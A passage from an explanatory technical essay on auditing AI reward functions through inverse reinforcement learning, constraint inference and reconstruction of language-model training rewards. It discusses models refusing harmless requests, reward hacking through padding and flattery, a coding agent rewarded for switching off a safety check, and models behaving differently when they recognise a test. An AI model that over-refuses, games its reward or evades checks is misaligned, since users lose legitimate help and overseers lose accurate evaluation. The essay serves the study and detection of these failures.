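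Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the gap between predicted and observed behaviour. A prohibition that rules out a share p of the expected behaviour narrows the gap by −ln(1 − p). In their main tests, each prohibition had to narrow the gap by at least 0.1, which meant ruling out at least 9.5 percent of the expected behaviour. "No lawns" narrows it by 0.31, well above the minimum. Choosing prohibitions one at a time can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen set always rules out at least 63 percent as much of the expected behaviour as the best set of the same size.

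### Reading the list

If a harm is missing from the inferred list, the reward function may not penalize it. In the example, the town wants to protect flowerbeds, lawns and ponds, but only damage to lawns is on the list.

Ponds are missing because the robot had nothing to gain by driving through one. The log would look the same whether or not the engineers had forbidden ponds. Scobee and Sastry saw this happen on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where the agent had to travel along the bottom from the left corner to the right. Their procedure missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the agent would hardly ever have made that move anyway.

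The evidence against a flowerbed penalty is much stronger, because the robot crossed beds 17 times, but this shows only that crossing is not forbidden. Once lawns are ruled out, a robot with no flowerbed penalty would have taken the path on about 2 percent of deliveries, and this one took it on 15 percent. Maximum-entropy IRL estimates a penalty of about 2.3 from that difference, which is small compared with the town's standard of 30. It makes sense for an auditor to use constraint inference to draw up a shortlist of harms, and then estimate a weight for each.

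A harm can also be on the list by mistake. The robot might avoid lawns only because grass drains the battery and its reward penalizes power use. An auditor who left power out of the assumed reward would wrongly conclude that lawns are protected. This is a serious weakness because an auditor who has to infer prohibitions from behaviour will rarely know the rest of the reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that most methods assume a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints would explain the same behaviour. Some newer methods estimate both together, which makes the ambiguity worse.

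Even when the reward is known, a prohibition may be hard to tell from a modest penalty. The survey uses an example with two routes to compare how constraints and penalties carry over to new environments. The first route earns 10 and the second earns 9, but the agent always takes the second. Either a ban on the first route or a penalty of, say, 1.5 for taking it would explain this. If the second route earns only 8 in a new setting, an agent with the ban will still take it, but an agent with the penalty will switch to the first route, which is worth 8.5 to it after the penalty. An auditor can tell the two apart by raising the gain from the harm, as in the flowerbed tests.

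### How well constraint inference works

Scobee and Sastry also tested their procedure on other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had estimated the reward from walks across the same floor when it was empty. The procedure detected the obstacle, but it marked only some of the squares that the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others.

An auditor could compare two versions of a robot in the same way, by estimating the reward from one version's log and looking for prohibitions in the other's. If the reward is estimated from the new version's log, an update may have removed any prohibitions inferred from the old version's log.

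The procedure can find a prohibition only if every recorded route respects it, so a single accidental skid onto the grass would remove "no lawns" from the list. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to settings where actions have uncertain results, and estimates the agent's tolerance for risk along with its prohibitions. The extended method permits an action if its chance of leading to a forbidden state is low enough. This would handle a robot that occasionally skids, but not one that usually keeps off lawns and sometimes crosses one on purpose.

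*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison of constraint-inference methods. Nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers obey, so the researchers added their own, trained agents to respect them and recorded the agents' behaviour. They then tested how well four methods recovered the constraints from that behaviour in five simulated robot tasks and a highway simulation built from recordings of German traffic. For each method, they trained a new agent under the inferred constraint and measured how often it broke the true one.

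No method was best on every task. In a task with a pendulum that earned more reward on the forbidden side, the methods' violation rates ranged from 39 to 100 percent. On the highway, they ranged from 14 to 33 percent for a speed limit and from 19 to 41 percent for a minimum distance between cars. In a task with a four-legged robot, no method exceeded 2 percent.

These scores are an imperfect guide for an auditor, because a method can achieve a low violation rate by forbidding too much. The method with the fewest violations on the highway also earned far less reward than the others. Someone training a cautious robot might accept the lost reward, but for an auditor a false prohibition is the more dangerous error, because it makes a harm seem guarded against when it isn't.

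The researchers also added violations to the recorded behaviour, so that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the recordings contained at least one. The new agents' violation rates rose significantly as the share increased. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust of the four, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80 percent. This is a problem for an auditor who starts from exploits, because the log of an agent that exploits its reward will often be full of violations.

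Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, prove that an observer can recover linear constraints exactly if it knows how many there are and when they restrict the agent. An auditor would seldom know either. Most tests of constraint inference have used simulated environments, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

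### Telling trading algorithms apart

Yang and colleagues applied IRL to algorithms that were trading real money. Several of the researchers had worked for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, and they wanted to help regulators recognize trading strategies, for instance when looking for fraud. They used a month of records for the E-mini S&P 500, a US stock index futures contract that about 10,000 accounts traded on a typical day. The records included every order, change and cancellation, timed to the millisecond.

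The researchers sorted market conditions into 243 states by rating five quantities as high, neutral or low. These were the trader's own holdings and the balance between buy and sell orders at each of four price levels. The actions were placing or cancelling orders at various prices. The researchers then took the ten accounts with the highest trading volume, split each account's activity into 80 samples and estimated a reward function from each sample.

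For each pair of traders, a standard classifier was trained on 60 samples per trader and tested on the rest. With rewards inferred by a version of Ng and Russell's margin method, it was right 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With rewards inferred by a Bayesian method, it averaged 96.5 percent and scored at least 80 percent for every pair. The Bayesian method assumes that similar market conditions carry similar rewards, and it allows a trader to act differently at different times in the same conditions. The margin method, which had worked well on simulated traders in the group's earlier research, assumes one fixed action for each state.

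The 96.5 percent figure is probably somewhat too high. The samples appear to be two-hour windows, some of which overlap by an hour, so a random split would often put part of the same trading session in both the training and the test data. The margin method had the same advantage, so the overlap doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

A bigger limit for an auditor is that recognizing a trader is much easier than measuring a penalty. The classifier needs only an estimated reward that stays fairly stable for one trader and differs between traders. If the method underestimated every trader's dislike of risk by half, the classifier could still tell the traders apart perfectly. The researchers had no access to the traders' real objectives, so they could not check whether any estimated reward was correct. Even the trader categories they used in a separate grouping exercise, such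 as "high frequency" and "opportunistic", came from rules about volume and holdings and from inspecting charts.

The 243 states also include no measure of harm to other traders or to the market. To estimate a penalty for placing orders meant to mislead, for example, the researchers would have to add a feature that detects them. They would then need to test the method on at least one algorithm whose code shows the true penalty.

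## Reconstructing the training reward of a language model

An auditor of a language model can sometimes get a copy of the model from before its reward-based training, which nobody had for the trading algorithms. If the reward penalized insults, the trained model should insult people less often than the earlier copy did. Under one common form of training, the auditor can calculate the size of the penalty from the size of this change.

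### From a change in behaviour to a weight

A language model that chases reward without restraint may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a charge for moving away from the baseline model, so that training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained, baseline)

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(P_trained / P_baseline) over the trained model's own answers, where each P is the probability a model gives an answer. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. Researchers call training with this penalty KL-regularized training. A larger β holds the model closer to its old behaviour, the opposite of β's effect in the earlier robot examples.

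One policy maximizes this objective exactly. For each prompt, it is

P_trained(answer) = P_baseline(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the effect of a small β: the reward dominates, the model moves further from the baseline, and reward hacking becomes more likely. Rearranging the formula gives

reward = β × log(P_trained / P_baseline) + a constant for the prompt

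*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds an auditing method on this identity, which also underlies direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The identity's constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when an auditor compares two answers.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that three flaws each appear in 10 percent of the baseline model's answers to some prompt. The weight of a flaw, relative to answers without it, is

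β × [log(rate after / rate before) − log((1 − rate after) / (1 − rate before))]

| Flaw | Rate before | Rate after | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 10% | 1% | −0.24 |
| Invented quotations | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Flattery | 10% | 30% | +0.135 |

For insults, the calculation is 0.1 × (−2.303 − 0.095). The as-if reward is negative for insults, zero for invented quotations and positive for flattery, so an auditor looking for missing penalties would investigate the last two.

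If the developer hasn't disclosed β, the auditor can conclude only that an insult loses 2.4β and flattery gains 1.35β, so an insult loses about 1.8 times as much as flattery gains. As with the delivery robot, the auditor can infer only the ratio between the weights from behaviour, because multiplying the reward and β by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out.

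Each calculated weight also includes the effect of other features that tend to accompany the flaw. Suppose the reward deducts 0.24 for an invented quotation but adds 0.24 for vivid detail, and the model's invented quotations are always vivid. The rate of invention stays at 10 percent, so the calculated weight is zero even though the penalty exists. The auditor could check for this by comparing vivid answers that contain real quotations with vivid answers that contain invented ones.

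### Choosing the two models

The formula returns a reward for almost any pair of models, whatever caused the difference between them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a model is always the KL-regularized optimum of the reward calculated from its log ratio to the baseline model, as long as the baseline could have produced everything the trained model produces. Finding such a reward is therefore not evidence that anyone trained with it. The auditor has to know from another source that reward-based training caused the difference.

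The calculated weight also depends on the choice of baseline. Developers usually teach a raw model to imitate good answers before they start reward-based training. Suppose the raw model invents quotations in 30 percent of its answers, imitation reduces this to 10 percent, and reward-based training leaves it there. An auditor who compares the finished model with the raw one will calculate a weight of −0.135 and conclude that the reward penalizes invented quotations. Comparing the finished model with the imitation-trained one gives the correct weight of zero.

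*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses models that allow this comparison. Its three series, two from Tülu 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and one from OLMo 2 (13 billion), each include the raw model and a checkpoint from every later stage of training. When a company offers a model only through its own interface, outsiders can't use the log ratio unless the company also gives them a baseline.

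*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that a real network can represent only some of the rewards that DPO's identity allows. If the true reward is not one of them, DPO learns a substitute that depends on how often each comparison appears in the data, and the resulting model may rank some answers in the opposite order from the true reward. A positive weight on a harm inferred from such a model could therefore come from the limits of the network rather than from the true reward.

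### Learning a reward from samples

An auditor who can already recognize a harm only needs to count how often it appears before and after training. Reconstructing the whole reward is meant to find things the auditor hasn't thought of. To do this, the auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the model before and after training, then trains a separate network to score the trained model's answers higher.

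Beigi and colleagues call their version contrastive IRL. For each prompt, the network sees one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline model, and has to pick out the first. The probability it gives to answer i is

exp(R_i) / Σ exp(R_j)

where R is the network's score and the sum runs over all five answers. Both Z and the baseline probabilities cancel out of this expression, so the auditor needs only samples of text from each model.

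The insult example shows why this works. In a pair of answers, one from each model, the probability that only the trained model's answer contains an insult is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, and the probability that only the baseline model's does is 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099. Among pairs with exactly one insulting answer, the odds are therefore 11 to 1 that it came from the baseline model. The network predicts this best if it scores an insulting answer lower by log 11, or about 2.4, and multiplying by β gives the 0.24 from the table.

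Three earlier studies, by overlapping groups of researchers mainly at Imperial College London, also reconstructed the reward from a model's answers before and after training. All three trained small models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, so they could compare the reconstructed reward with the true one.

- Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used a margin method on two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters.
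- Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used a Bayesian method on six models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters.
- Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, gave extra emphasis to pairs that the inferred reward got wrong or nearly tied. Their four models had 135 million to 410 million parameters, and they collected 20,000 pairs for each model family.

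Beigi and colleagues worked on a larger scale, mostly with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 2023. They trained it on five existing reward models in turn and tried to recover each one from how the model's answers changed.

### Comparing the result with the true reward

Joselowitz and colleagues inferred rewards that classified comments as toxic or harmless with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger. But the 1,500 training examples were comments that people had already labelled, and the harmless ones were used in place of a perfectly trained model's answers. The result therefore shows that the method can learn toxicity from clean examples, which is easier than recovering it from what a trained model wrote.

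The smaller model's figure is also doubtful. In the appendix's error analysis, its inferred reward correctly classified only 50 percent of the toxic test comments but 99.2 percent of the harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be about 75 percent.

Beigi and colleagues learned from model outputs and compared the reconstructed scores with those of the original reward model. They write that the rank correlation was at least 0.89 in every configuration, but their table shows 0.89 for one reward model and 0.81 to 0.88 for the other four. The reconstruction and the original ranked pairs of answers the same way 84 to 88 percent of the time. That is still a good match, but it required about 50,000 pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.79.

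However, a high overall correlation is weak evidence about any one harm. Suppose a reward deducts three standard deviations for a harm found in 1 percent of answers, and a reconstruction is perfect except that it omits this penalty. If the harm is unrelated to the rest of the score, the Pearson correlation between the reward and the reconstruction is still about 0.96, while the highest that Beigi and colleagues report is 0.91. A reconstruction could therefore beat every result in the paper and still be wrong about the one penalty the auditor cares about, so an auditor needs the error for each harm separately.

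The results of Patel and colleagues show that a reconstruction can get better at sorting answers while getting worse at matching the reward. They measured the mismatch with STARC, a distance between two reward functions that ignores differences in overall scale and level. In their table, the STARC error was 0.82 to 0.85 for the self-supervised versions of their method, which find their own failures without toxicity labels, and 0.69 to 0.71 for the standard methods. The self-supervised error was 16 to 24 percent higher, although they write in the text that it was the lowest.

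The same versions were the best classifiers, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.77 and 0.80, compared with 0.75 and 0.76. The versions that did lower the STARC error, to 0.63 and 0.67, used true toxicity labels to find the failures. An auditor can get such labels for toxicity, but not for a harm that nobody has identified. The difference between classification accuracy and STARC error matters most when a penalty exists but is too small, because a reward can rank every toxic answer below every harmless one and still get the size of the gap badly wrong.

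### When training changes little

An auditor may infer a weight of zero for a penalty that training failed to enforce. In some of Joselowitz and colleagues' training runs, the reward penalized toxicity, but the models' toxicity scores barely moved. The reward inferred for the smaller model then identified none of the toxic comments, and the one for the larger model identified 16 to 20 percent. Someone without access to the true reward could easily have reported that it had no toxicity penalty.

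Even their successful runs give inconsistent penalty weights. Training cut the share of toxic continuations from 12.4 to 6.7 percent in the smaller model, but only from 23.7 to 22.2 percent in the larger one. β started at 0.035 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. Putting these numbers into the identity gives a rough penalty weight of 0.024 for the smaller model and 0.008 for the larger, although the same kind of classifier supplied the reward for both. The identity applies to a model that has reached the optimum, and at least one of these probably hadn't.

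*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning passes on a reward model's biases in weakened form, so the shifts in the trained model are measurable but small. An auditor who measures no shift in a behaviour should therefore check a behaviour that the reward is known to have targeted before interpreting the result. If that behaviour has barely changed either, the absence of a shift in the first is weak evidence about the reward.

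Having too few examples of a harm causes similar problems. When Patel and colleagues reduced the share of pairs that contrasted a toxic answer with a harmless one, every method became less accurate, and their own method was sometimes less accurate than the standard methods. Their prompts had been selected to provoke toxic language, but a harm that appears once in 10,000 answers would probably not appear in a sample of 1,000.

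### Narrowing the candidates

As with the robots, many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues saved an inferred reward after each of 60 passes through the data and compared eight of them that classified comments about equally well. Some mostly punished toxic text, while others mostly rewarded harmless text. Two of the studies try to reduce this ambiguity.

Patel and colleagues require the inferred reward to separate the failed pairs by a wider margin than the others. They prove that this shrinks the set of rewards that satisfy all the requirements, which is true of nearly any added requirement. They conclude from this that the distance to the true reward cannot increase, but that doesn't follow. For example, if the evidence puts the penalty for insults between 0.1 and 0.4 and the true value is 0.24, a new rule that the penalty must be at least 0.3 narrows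 the range to between 0.3 and 0.4, which excludes the true value.

This could easily happen in practice. Two equally polite answers should have nearly the same score, and forcing a gap between them distorts the reward. Some pairs are also misleading by chance. In the insult example, the trained model wrote the insult in 1 of every 12 pairs that contained exactly one insult. A method that assumes the trained model's answer is always better would treat those pairs as failures and give extra weight to noise.

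Bou and colleagues keep a probability distribution over the weights and update it in five rounds, each with a fifth of the data. They track progress with the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which in their setup is the sum of the logs of the weights' variances. It fell in every round for Llama-3.2-1B, the only Llama model in the study. They take this as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking.

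Total uncertainty, measured by the log-determinant, can fall while the auditor learns nothing about a particular harm. Suppose the weights for insults and for leaking private data each start with a variance of 1. If the prompts never touch on private data, the variance for insults might fall to 0.01 while the variance for leaking private data stays at 1. The log-determinant then drops from 0 to −4.6, the same drop as if both variances had fallen to 0.1. Reporting the variance for each harm separately would solve this, provided that the auditor knows which combination of the model's internal features corresponds to leaking private data.

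The same study found that the uncertainty of the inferred reward rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Much of this correlation is probably due to the reward being a weighted sum of features, since the variance of such a sum grows as the features move away from their average. High uncertainty is still a useful sign that a text is unfamiliar, but it may not flag an answer that leaks private data in ordinary prose similar to the training data.

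### Retraining as a check

All four studies also retrained the baseline model on the inferred reward and compared the result with the original trained model. This is a harder test than scoring a fixed set of answers, because training exploits errors in the inferred reward.

Bou and colleagues give the clearest example. The reward they inferred after only one round of data produced a model that wrote fragments such as "Edit. And" and was more toxic than models trained on later versions of the reward. Rewards from the second round onwards produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Training exploited a gap in the first reward, and anyone could see this without the true reward because the output was plainly broken.

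In the other studies the retrained models came close to the originals, although some of the comparisons are weaker than they look.

- In the smaller model of Joselowitz and colleagues, retraining brought toxic continuations down to 6.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent after the original training. In the larger one the figures were 22.3 and 22.2 percent, but the untrained model was at 23.7 percent, so there was hardly any change to reproduce.
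- Patel and colleagues got toxicity down to about 6 percent with their method and 9 percent with standard IRL. The true reward achieved 4 percent.
- Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between answers from the original and retrained models. The retrained models won 45.8 to 49.2 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The paper's introduction describes these rates as within 2 points of 50, which holds for three of the five reward models.

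Beigi and colleagues also write that retraining recovered 96 to 99 percent of the original improvement. In their comparison of methods, it recovered 94 percent, raising the true reward from 2.15 for the baseline model to 4.41, compared with 4.55 for the original model. The divergence from the original model fell by only about half, from 0.046 to 0.024. DPO came closer to the original on both measures without producing a separate reward.

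A retrained model can match the original even if the inferred reward lacks a penalty that the true reward has. For example, if the baseline model never leaks private data on the test prompts, both models will pass whether or not their rewards penalize leaks. To test for missing penalties by retraining, the auditor has to include prompts where the harm is possible and would increase the reward if it were not penalized.

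### Reading the reconstructed reward

A reconstructed reward is itself a neural network, and its scores come without reasons. Beigi and colleagues try to break each score into parts. The last layer of their network computes a weighted sum of internal numbers that mean little individually. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses such numbers as a few active features from a large dictionary, and the score then becomes

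R = ω1·f1 + ω2·f2 + ... + a constant

This has the same form as a hand-written reward, except that the features come from the data. An answer's score of 2.1 might consist of 1.5 for answering the question, 0.8 for restating it at length and −0.2 for a rude phrase. GPT-4o labels the features by summarizing the passages that activate them most.

To find the features behind an exploit, the researchers collect hacked answers and calculate how much each feature adds to the answers' scores. They flag a feature if its contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual value. In a test with padded answers, they flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups of wordiness, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. In a test with a model that refused too much, they flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging.

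The method uses these features to detect hacked answers. Given one hacked answer and one normal one, it scored the hacked one higher 86 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 68 to 72 percent for the original reward model's score. For padding, the method reached 88 percent and a simple rule of thumb 79 percent. The precision above 90 percent claimed in the abstract does not appear in the tables, where the nearest figure is the area under the precision–recall curve, 0.78 to 0.84.

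Retraining the over-cautious model gave better evidence that the flagged features matter. With a penalty on those features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly.

The paper says the method found these patterns without anyone specifying what to look for. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked answers for each kind of exploit, and the paper's limitations section acknowledges that collecting them takes some prior knowledge of what hacking looks like.

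The scorecard is also poor at finding missing penalties. It flags features that add to the score, such as a bonus for length, but a harm that the reward ignores adds nothing to the score. Such a harm may not even appear as a feature, because the autoencoder is trained partly to favour features that affect the score. In the earlier example, the scorecard could reveal the reward for flattery but would probably miss the invented quotations.

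A simpler and better test for missing penalties is to add the harm to an existing text and see how the score changes. Joselowitz and colleagues did this with several comments. When they rewrote one harmless comment in abusive language, the true reward fell from 5.19 to −1.92. The inferred reward fell from 15.87 to 1.77 for the smaller model and from 16.02 to −9.58 for the larger. The rewards inferred after the failed training runs hardly changed, as expected if toxicity had no weight in them. The test works only for harms that the auditor thinks to add.

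### What nobody has tested yet

In all these experiments the researchers chose the reward themselves, and they mostly knew which flaw to look for. Three of the four studies concern toxicity, which classifiers detect easily and which the training usually changed a great deal. As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of IR3 and no published test of any of these methods on a model close to the current frontier. A frontier model might also behave differently when it recognizes a test, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual conditions for identifying a reward no longer hold in that case.

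The closest newer work is Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal's *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). They infer rewards to train models, not to audit them, and limit the reward to eight named features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, length and topic. The result is much easier to read than a network with a dictionary of unnamed features, but a harm outside the list can never receive its own weight.

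The results of Wiliński and colleagues also suggest that an inferred reward can tell two models apart but be much less useful for choosing among one model's answers. Their inferred rewards scored an answer by GPT-5.1 above one by a 20-billion-parameter open model in 83 to 91 percent of random pairings. When they used the same rewards to choose the best of 16 answers from the open model, a judge preferred the chosen answer to a random alternative only 58 percent of the time, excluding ties. The researchers suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much. Even so, an auditor's task is closer to the second test, because the auditor wants to know which of one model's possible answers the reward favours.

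None of the four studies included the experiment that would be most useful to an auditor. In it, one team would train two copies of a model on rewards that differ in a single penalty, such as one for leaking private data. A second team would receive the baseline model and both trained copies, without knowing which penalty was missing or from which copy's reward. If the second team could identify the missing penalty, and in a repeat of the experiment could identify one that was merely too small, that would be direct evidence that these methods find missing penalties.

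## What behaviour cannot determine about the reward

Even unlimited data would leave some gaps in a reconstructed reward, because two different reward functions can lead an agent to behave in exactly the same way. A reward is identifiable if enough data would single it out. Behaviour alone almost never identifies a reward in this strict sense, since doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged.

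Much of this ambiguity does not harm an audit. If every reward that fits the behaviour penalizes crossing a flowerbed less than it penalizes a 5-minute delay, it doesn't matter that infinitely many rewards fit. The ambiguity is a problem when some of the rewards that fit have an adequate penalty and others have none.

### Potential shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward without changing which policies are best. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential of that state, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

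R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is again the discount factor. The potential has to be zero in any state that ends the task.

Suppose the delivery robot doesn't discount (γ = 1), and the potential is 5 on a flowerbed and 0 everywhere else. The robot now gains 5 points when it enters a bed and loses 5 when it leaves. These cancel out by the time it arrives, so the robot behaves as before. If the original reward deducted 3 points for entering a bed, the new one adds 2 for entering and deducts 5 for leaving. An auditor who looked up the reward for driving onto a bed would find a bonus, although the robot still loses 3 points in total by crossing it.

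The opposite mistake, believing a harm is penalized when it isn't, is worse for an audit. If the potential is −5 inside the flowerbeds, a reward that otherwise ignores them deducts 5 points when the agent enters and returns them when it leaves. An auditor who saw only the entry might conclude that the engineers had protected the beds.

The extra terms also cancel with discounting. At γ = 0.9, entering the bed adds 4.5 points and leaving it one step later deducts 5, which is 4.5 when discounted to the moment of entry. Along any complete route, the extra terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(start), which is the same for every route from the same starting point.

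Potential shaping therefore does not distort the auditor's comparison if the courses of action start in the same place and the auditor follows each one to its end. If a recording stops while the robot is still on the bed, the comparison could be off by 5 points.

The shaping reward in CoastRunners was not potential-based. With undiscounted potential-based shaping, the boat would have gained nothing by circling, because it would have lost any points it gained along the way by the time it returned to where it started.

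For a language model that gives one answer and stops, the prompt is the starting state and the answer ends the task. The potential after the answer is zero, so shaping only subtracts the same constant, Φ(prompt), from the reward of every answer to that prompt. This constant cancels like the one in the log-ratio formula. Shaping can still mislead an auditor when an agent takes many steps. A coding agent's reward might add 5 points for switching off a safety check and deduct 5 for switching it back on, and an auditor who scored only the first step would wrongly conclude that the reward favours switching the check off.

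### Harms that happen by chance

An action can have several possible results, and an agent that maximizes its average reward responds only to the average over those results. An engineer could therefore move reward from one result to another, keeping the average the same, without changing the agent's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state.

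Suppose a narrow path runs beside a flowerbed, and a robot using the path has a 10 percent chance of skidding onto the flowers. One reward deducts 3 points for a skid and nothing otherwise, which averages −0.3. Another adds 6 points for a skid and deducts 1 for staying on the path, which also averages −0.3 (0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 1). The robot will use the path equally often under both rewards, although the first penalizes the harm and the second encourages it.

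This damages the audit, and the damage may stay hidden until conditions change. If rain raises the chance of a skid to 50 percent, the slippery path is worth −1.5 points on average under the first reward and +2.5 under the second. A robot trained on the second reward in wet weather would seek out that path.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart in the new conditions as the STARC distance allows, however slightly those conditions differ from the old ones.

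An auditor can get around this by assuming that damaged flowers have the same weight whatever caused the damage and that undamaged flowers have none. An average of −0.3 at a 10 percent risk then implies a penalty of 3. This assumption is reasonable for a short reward that engineers wrote by hand, but riskier for a reward model, which might well score accidental damage differently from deliberate damage.

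### What an agent's mistakes reveal

Suppose an auditor knows exactly how often a noisy agent chooses each action in every situation. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that if the agent follows the exponential rule, potential shaping and redistribution are the only remaining ambiguities in the reward. The same holds for a closely related model in which the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

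Skalse and Abate point out that all the rewards that fit such an agent rank every policy in the same order, provided the environment stays the same. An auditor could therefore take two policies that differ only in how many flowerbeds they damage and work out which one the reward ranks higher.

An agent that never makes mistakes reveals less about its reward than one that sometimes does, because the reward for an inferior action can be anything that keeps it inferior. If crossing a bed saves 4 minutes and a perfect robot always crosses, the penalty for crossing could be 0, 2 or 3.9. A noisy robot with β = 1 would cross 98, 88 or 52 percent of the time under those penalties, so the penalty can be estimated from how often it crosses.

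How much behaviour reveals about the reward also depends on the form of the noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two agents that choose between options worth 0 and 2. One follows the exponential rule and picks the better option 88 percent of the time, which fits only a reward gap of 2 between the options. The other has a different incentive to vary its choices, but this incentive is so weak that the agent always picks the better option, which fits any gap of 1 or more. A robot that always takes its highest-scoring route gives an auditor only this weaker kind of evidence.

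### Situations the agent never meets

A log of an agent's behaviour contains no evidence about whether the reward penalizes a harm that the agent never had the option of causing, even if the agent's choices are noisy.

The auditor learns slightly more from a pond that the robot could reach but never visits. If a detour to the pond would take a perfectly rational robot 30 extra minutes, and it never goes, then any bonus for visiting the pond is at most 30 points. The reward function could still penalize the visit adequately or not penalize it. To tell these apart, the auditor needs a delivery on which driving through the pond would save time.

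### Features that always occur together

In the original flowerbed example, crossing a bed saved the robot 4 minutes, so c was at most 4. Suppose that the path also leads past a pedestrian, and the reward deducts d points for each encounter. Avoiding the pedestrian then adds d to what the robot gained by crossing, just as saving battery power did, so

c ≤ 4 + d

If d is 1, little has changed. But if d is 26 or more, c could be 30, and the reward could meet the town's standard for flowerbeds even though the robot drove over one. The exploit would then be evidence of a strong penalty for crowding pedestrians, not of a missing penalty.

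If every trip along the path meets a pedestrian, the auditor can learn only the difference c − d. By varying the time saved, the auditor might find that this difference is 3, but that fits c = 3 and d = 0 as well as c = 33 and d = 30. Observing a million deliveries would give a very precise estimate of the difference but would not determine c.

For noisy agents whose rewards are weighted sums, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Hessian to identify which sets of weights behaviour can't separate. This matrix measures curvature, or how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour if and only if the curvature is zero in the direction from one to the other. In the example, that direction raises c and d by the same amount.

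These directions are the same whatever the true weights are. An auditor with a good simulator of the town can therefore find them before collecting any data and list the harms that will be indistinguishable in the log. For the other directions, the paper proves that the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of recordings, so four times as many recordings will roughly halve the error. If two features nearly always occur together, the curvature is close to zero and the auditor may need far more data.

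The obvious remedy is to observe a delivery that breaks the pattern, such as one early in the morning, when the path is empty. If the agent still crosses the bed to save 4 minutes, we can again infer that c ≤ 4, whatever d is.

Potential shaping is a special case of the same problem. The robot leaves every bed it enters, so its behaviour reveals only the sum of the rewards for entering and leaving.

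### When a limit restrains the agent

A company may cap a harm instead of penalizing it, or do both. A cap is active when the agent is at the limit it sets. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an agent that chose the better of two options 88 percent of the time is capped at 75 percent, and then chooses it exactly that often. An observer who doesn't know about the cap will infer that the options' rewards differ by about 1.1 points, when the true gap is 2. An observer who knows about the cap can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.1.

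Suppose the delivery robot saves 4 minutes by crossing a bed, β is 1, and the operators allow crossings on at most 75 percent of deliveries. If the robot crosses on exactly 75 percent, an auditor who overlooks the cap will estimate a penalty of 2.9 minutes. Because of the cap, any smaller penalty, including zero, fits the behaviour equally well. With no penalty, the robot would cross on 98 percent of deliveries if the operators lifted the cap.

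An active cap can therefore make a harm appear to carry a penalty when the reward doesn't penalize it. An inactive cap doesn't have this effect, so if a robot crosses on 60 percent of deliveries under the same rule, auditors can still estimate the penalty in the usual way. Auditors should ask what limits a company imposes outside the reward, and should be suspicious when a harm occurs exactly as often as a limit permits.

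### Separating goals from errors

The results so far assume that the auditor knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who must infer this as well. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. With no restriction on the planner, any reward can explain any behaviour. They argue that choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward does not solve this problem.

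Suppose the robot crosses flowerbeds to save time. Apart from the sensible explanation, at least three others fit every delivery perfectly:

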